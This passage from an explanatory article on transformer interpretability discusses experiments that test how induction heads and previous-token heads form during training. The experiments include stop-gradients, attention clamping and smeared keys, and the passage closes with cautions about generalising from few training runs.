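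| Stop the gradient where the induction head reads its keys | Neither head forms | The previous-token head can learn from some other signal | It needs the signal through those keys in this network |
| Give the previous-token head a tenth of the usual learning rate | The circuit forms later | A delay would show that the head's speed affects the timing | The run may be too short, or another solution may have won |
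| Clamp the previous-token head's attention to the preceding token | The circuit forms, sooner in long sequences | The other parts can develop around a perfect pattern | Something besides this attention pattern is missing |

A random head usually spreads its attention over many positions, so freezing all of its weights would leave the induction head with a blurred average in which the previous token hardly stands out. If the circuit failed to form, a researcher could say that this head's weights have to move away from random values like these. The claim wouldn't extend to networks with many heads, some of which might have useful patterns by chance. Dong and colleagues' models, which succeeded with frozen queries and keys, had more heads and trainable value matrices.

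The stop-gradient at the keys doesn't change the forward pass, and it lets the induction head's key matrix learn. The previous-token head would get a gradient only through its direct contribution to the prediction, and the preceding token doesn't help with that prediction here. In the closest published result, from Rofin and colleagues, myopic training failed on a task that needs much the same circuit. But their intervention blocked every gradient between positions, so the narrower stop-gradient would test this particular route better.

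Lowering the learning rate of each head in turn, in two pairs of runs, could distinguish between two accounts of the order in which the heads form. In the three-parameter model, previous-token attention forms last, so slowing it should delay only the final stage, while slowing matching should delay both matching and previous-token attention. If the previous-token head instead forms first, independently of the induction head, slowing it could also delay the induction head, but slowing the induction head would not delay the previous-token head.

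This clamp had little effect in the Omniglot networks. But those networks had short sequences and eight heads in the first layer, so the earlier formation predicted here for long sequences remains untested. Earlier formation would show the effect of supplying the pattern, but not whether the signal through the induction head normally creates that pattern.

Clamping the induction head's attention instead would remove both the previous-token head's function and its learning signal. The previous-token head would probably not form, but the network could still solve the task. We couldn't tell from the head's absence whether it needs the signal, because the network would no longer need the head either.

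### The same pair of heads on ordinary text

On ordinary text, a previous-token head is also useful immediately, because it helps predict the next token and, as Şahin and colleagues point out, can join pieces of words back together. They also found that information about the previous token can make later heads act more like induction heads before those heads are trained. They took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from a model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest induction score among the later, still random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, since scores can go up to 1, but the heads that responded most were also among the strongest at the end of ordinary training.

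Another experiment suggests that previous-token heads depend more on the induction task. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) retrained a two-layer language model with three million parameters, multiplying the loss on certain tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. A statistical measure had linked these tokens to the induction circuit, and most of them continued a repeated pair. Induction heads hardly formed with a factor of 0, but formed sooner and became stronger with factors of 2 and 4. The scores for previous-token heads followed a similar pattern. Models trained with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary models.

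If previous-token heads formed mainly for other purposes, removing the loss on these tokens should have affected those heads much less than it did. But the intervention removed all the training signal from these tokens, including the signal that trained the previous-token heads directly. It also affected more than pure induction, because the measure contrasts repeated pairs with word endings. With four runs per setting, the result is only suggestive.

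A stop-gradient at the induction head's keys would be more specific. All tokens would still count in the loss, and the previous-token head could still learn from its direct uses. On ordinary text, the previous-token head would probably be weaker or form later, though this too is an inference. If the previous-token head formed normally, Wang and Murfet's result would have to come from some other effect of the missing tokens. If it disappeared, the signal through the keys would be the main cause of its formation, provided the induction head's own key matrix still received its usual gradient at the start.

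### Smeared keys

Instead of interfering with a component's training, a researcher can change the architecture so that the circuit no longer needs it. Olsson and colleagues did this with a modification called smeared keys, which mixes information about the preceding token directly into each head's keys:

new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

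The sequence A B C A B shows how this works. At the second B, the head should attend to C, because C followed the first B. Suppose that a query and key score 10 if they come from the same token and 0 otherwise:

| s | Score at the first B | Score at C | Score at the second B | Attention on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | about 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 99.9% |

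At s = 1, the keys are ordinary and the head finds only copies of the current token, but when s is small, one head in a single layer can perform induction by itself.

The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The researchers predicted that if induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, this rise would also appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads were only one of several important mechanisms, part of the rise would come early and the rest at the usual time.

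The results matched the first prediction in both one-layer and deeper models. The experiment supports a computation claim, since giving the keys information about the preceding token was enough to replace a whole layer. It also suggests that the transition normally comes later because the keys lack this information at first. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They note that large models may use additional mechanisms and that the mechanism could change later in training.

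Şahin and colleagues found that in HAPAX, the difference between early and late tokens got worse over training, although the model did well on tasks that don't involve copying. When they measured this difference only at positions that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared from the ordinary model too. The measure in the smeared-key experiment therefore mostly tracks copying, so the experiment is stronger evidence about copying than about in-context learning in general.

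Smeared keys might also help in ways unrelated to induction, because every head can now search for pairs of tokens. A control could mix in the key from two positions back instead of one. This would add as many parameters and similar mixing, but a one-layer model still couldn't use it to find the token after an earlier match. If in-context learning improved as much with this version, induction would not be the explanation.

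Smeared keys had a clear effect, while clamping a previous-token pattern in the Omniglot networks did not. This may be because the clamped network still had to learn to copy the preceding token and to read the copy. With smeared keys, the head's own key matrix has already processed the preceding token, so neither step is needed. Smearing keys is therefore more like clamping the whole first-layer computation, which did speed up learning. This explanation is only plausible, because the models and tasks were very different.

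Smeared keys can't test the update or signal claims. They make the previous-token head less useful, change the gradient it receives and give the later head a new parameter, all at once. If the previous-token head failed to develop in such a model, any of these changes could be responsible.

### Needed in one set-up or needed in general

One-layer models with standard attention can't form induction heads, because a key contains no information about the preceding token. The smeared-key models can form them with one layer, so the two-layer requirement comes from the standard architecture rather than from the computation itself.

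A training set-up is a particular architecture, dataset, range of starting weights, optimizer and length of training. A component is necessary in one set-up if the circuit forms much less often without it, and necessary in general only if this holds for every set-up in some stated class. Failures in one set-up cannot prove the general claim, though a single run in which the circuit forms without the component can refute it. A mathematical argument can sometimes prove the general claim, as it does for standard one-layer models.

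Researchers often overgeneralize from experiments on one head when several heads are interchangeable. If the Omniglot networks were trained with only one active second-layer head, that head would look essential, though any of the other seven could have done the task. Conversely, a researcher who freezes one of eight heads and sees no effect may mistakenly conclude that the circuit doesn't need what that head computes. Freezing all the candidate heads together would test that claim better, with a control that freezes the same number of weights elsewhere.

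Even within one set-up, a few failures could be due to chance. If a circuit forms in none of four runs, the true rate of formation could still be as high as 53% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). With none of ten runs, it could be as high as 26%. Researchers who report such a failure should state the number of seeds and how long each run continued after the circuit would normally have appeared. In the three-number model, holding r constant delayed the circuit from step 694 to step 2,136, so a researcher who stopped at 1,500 steps would have recorded the delay as a failure.
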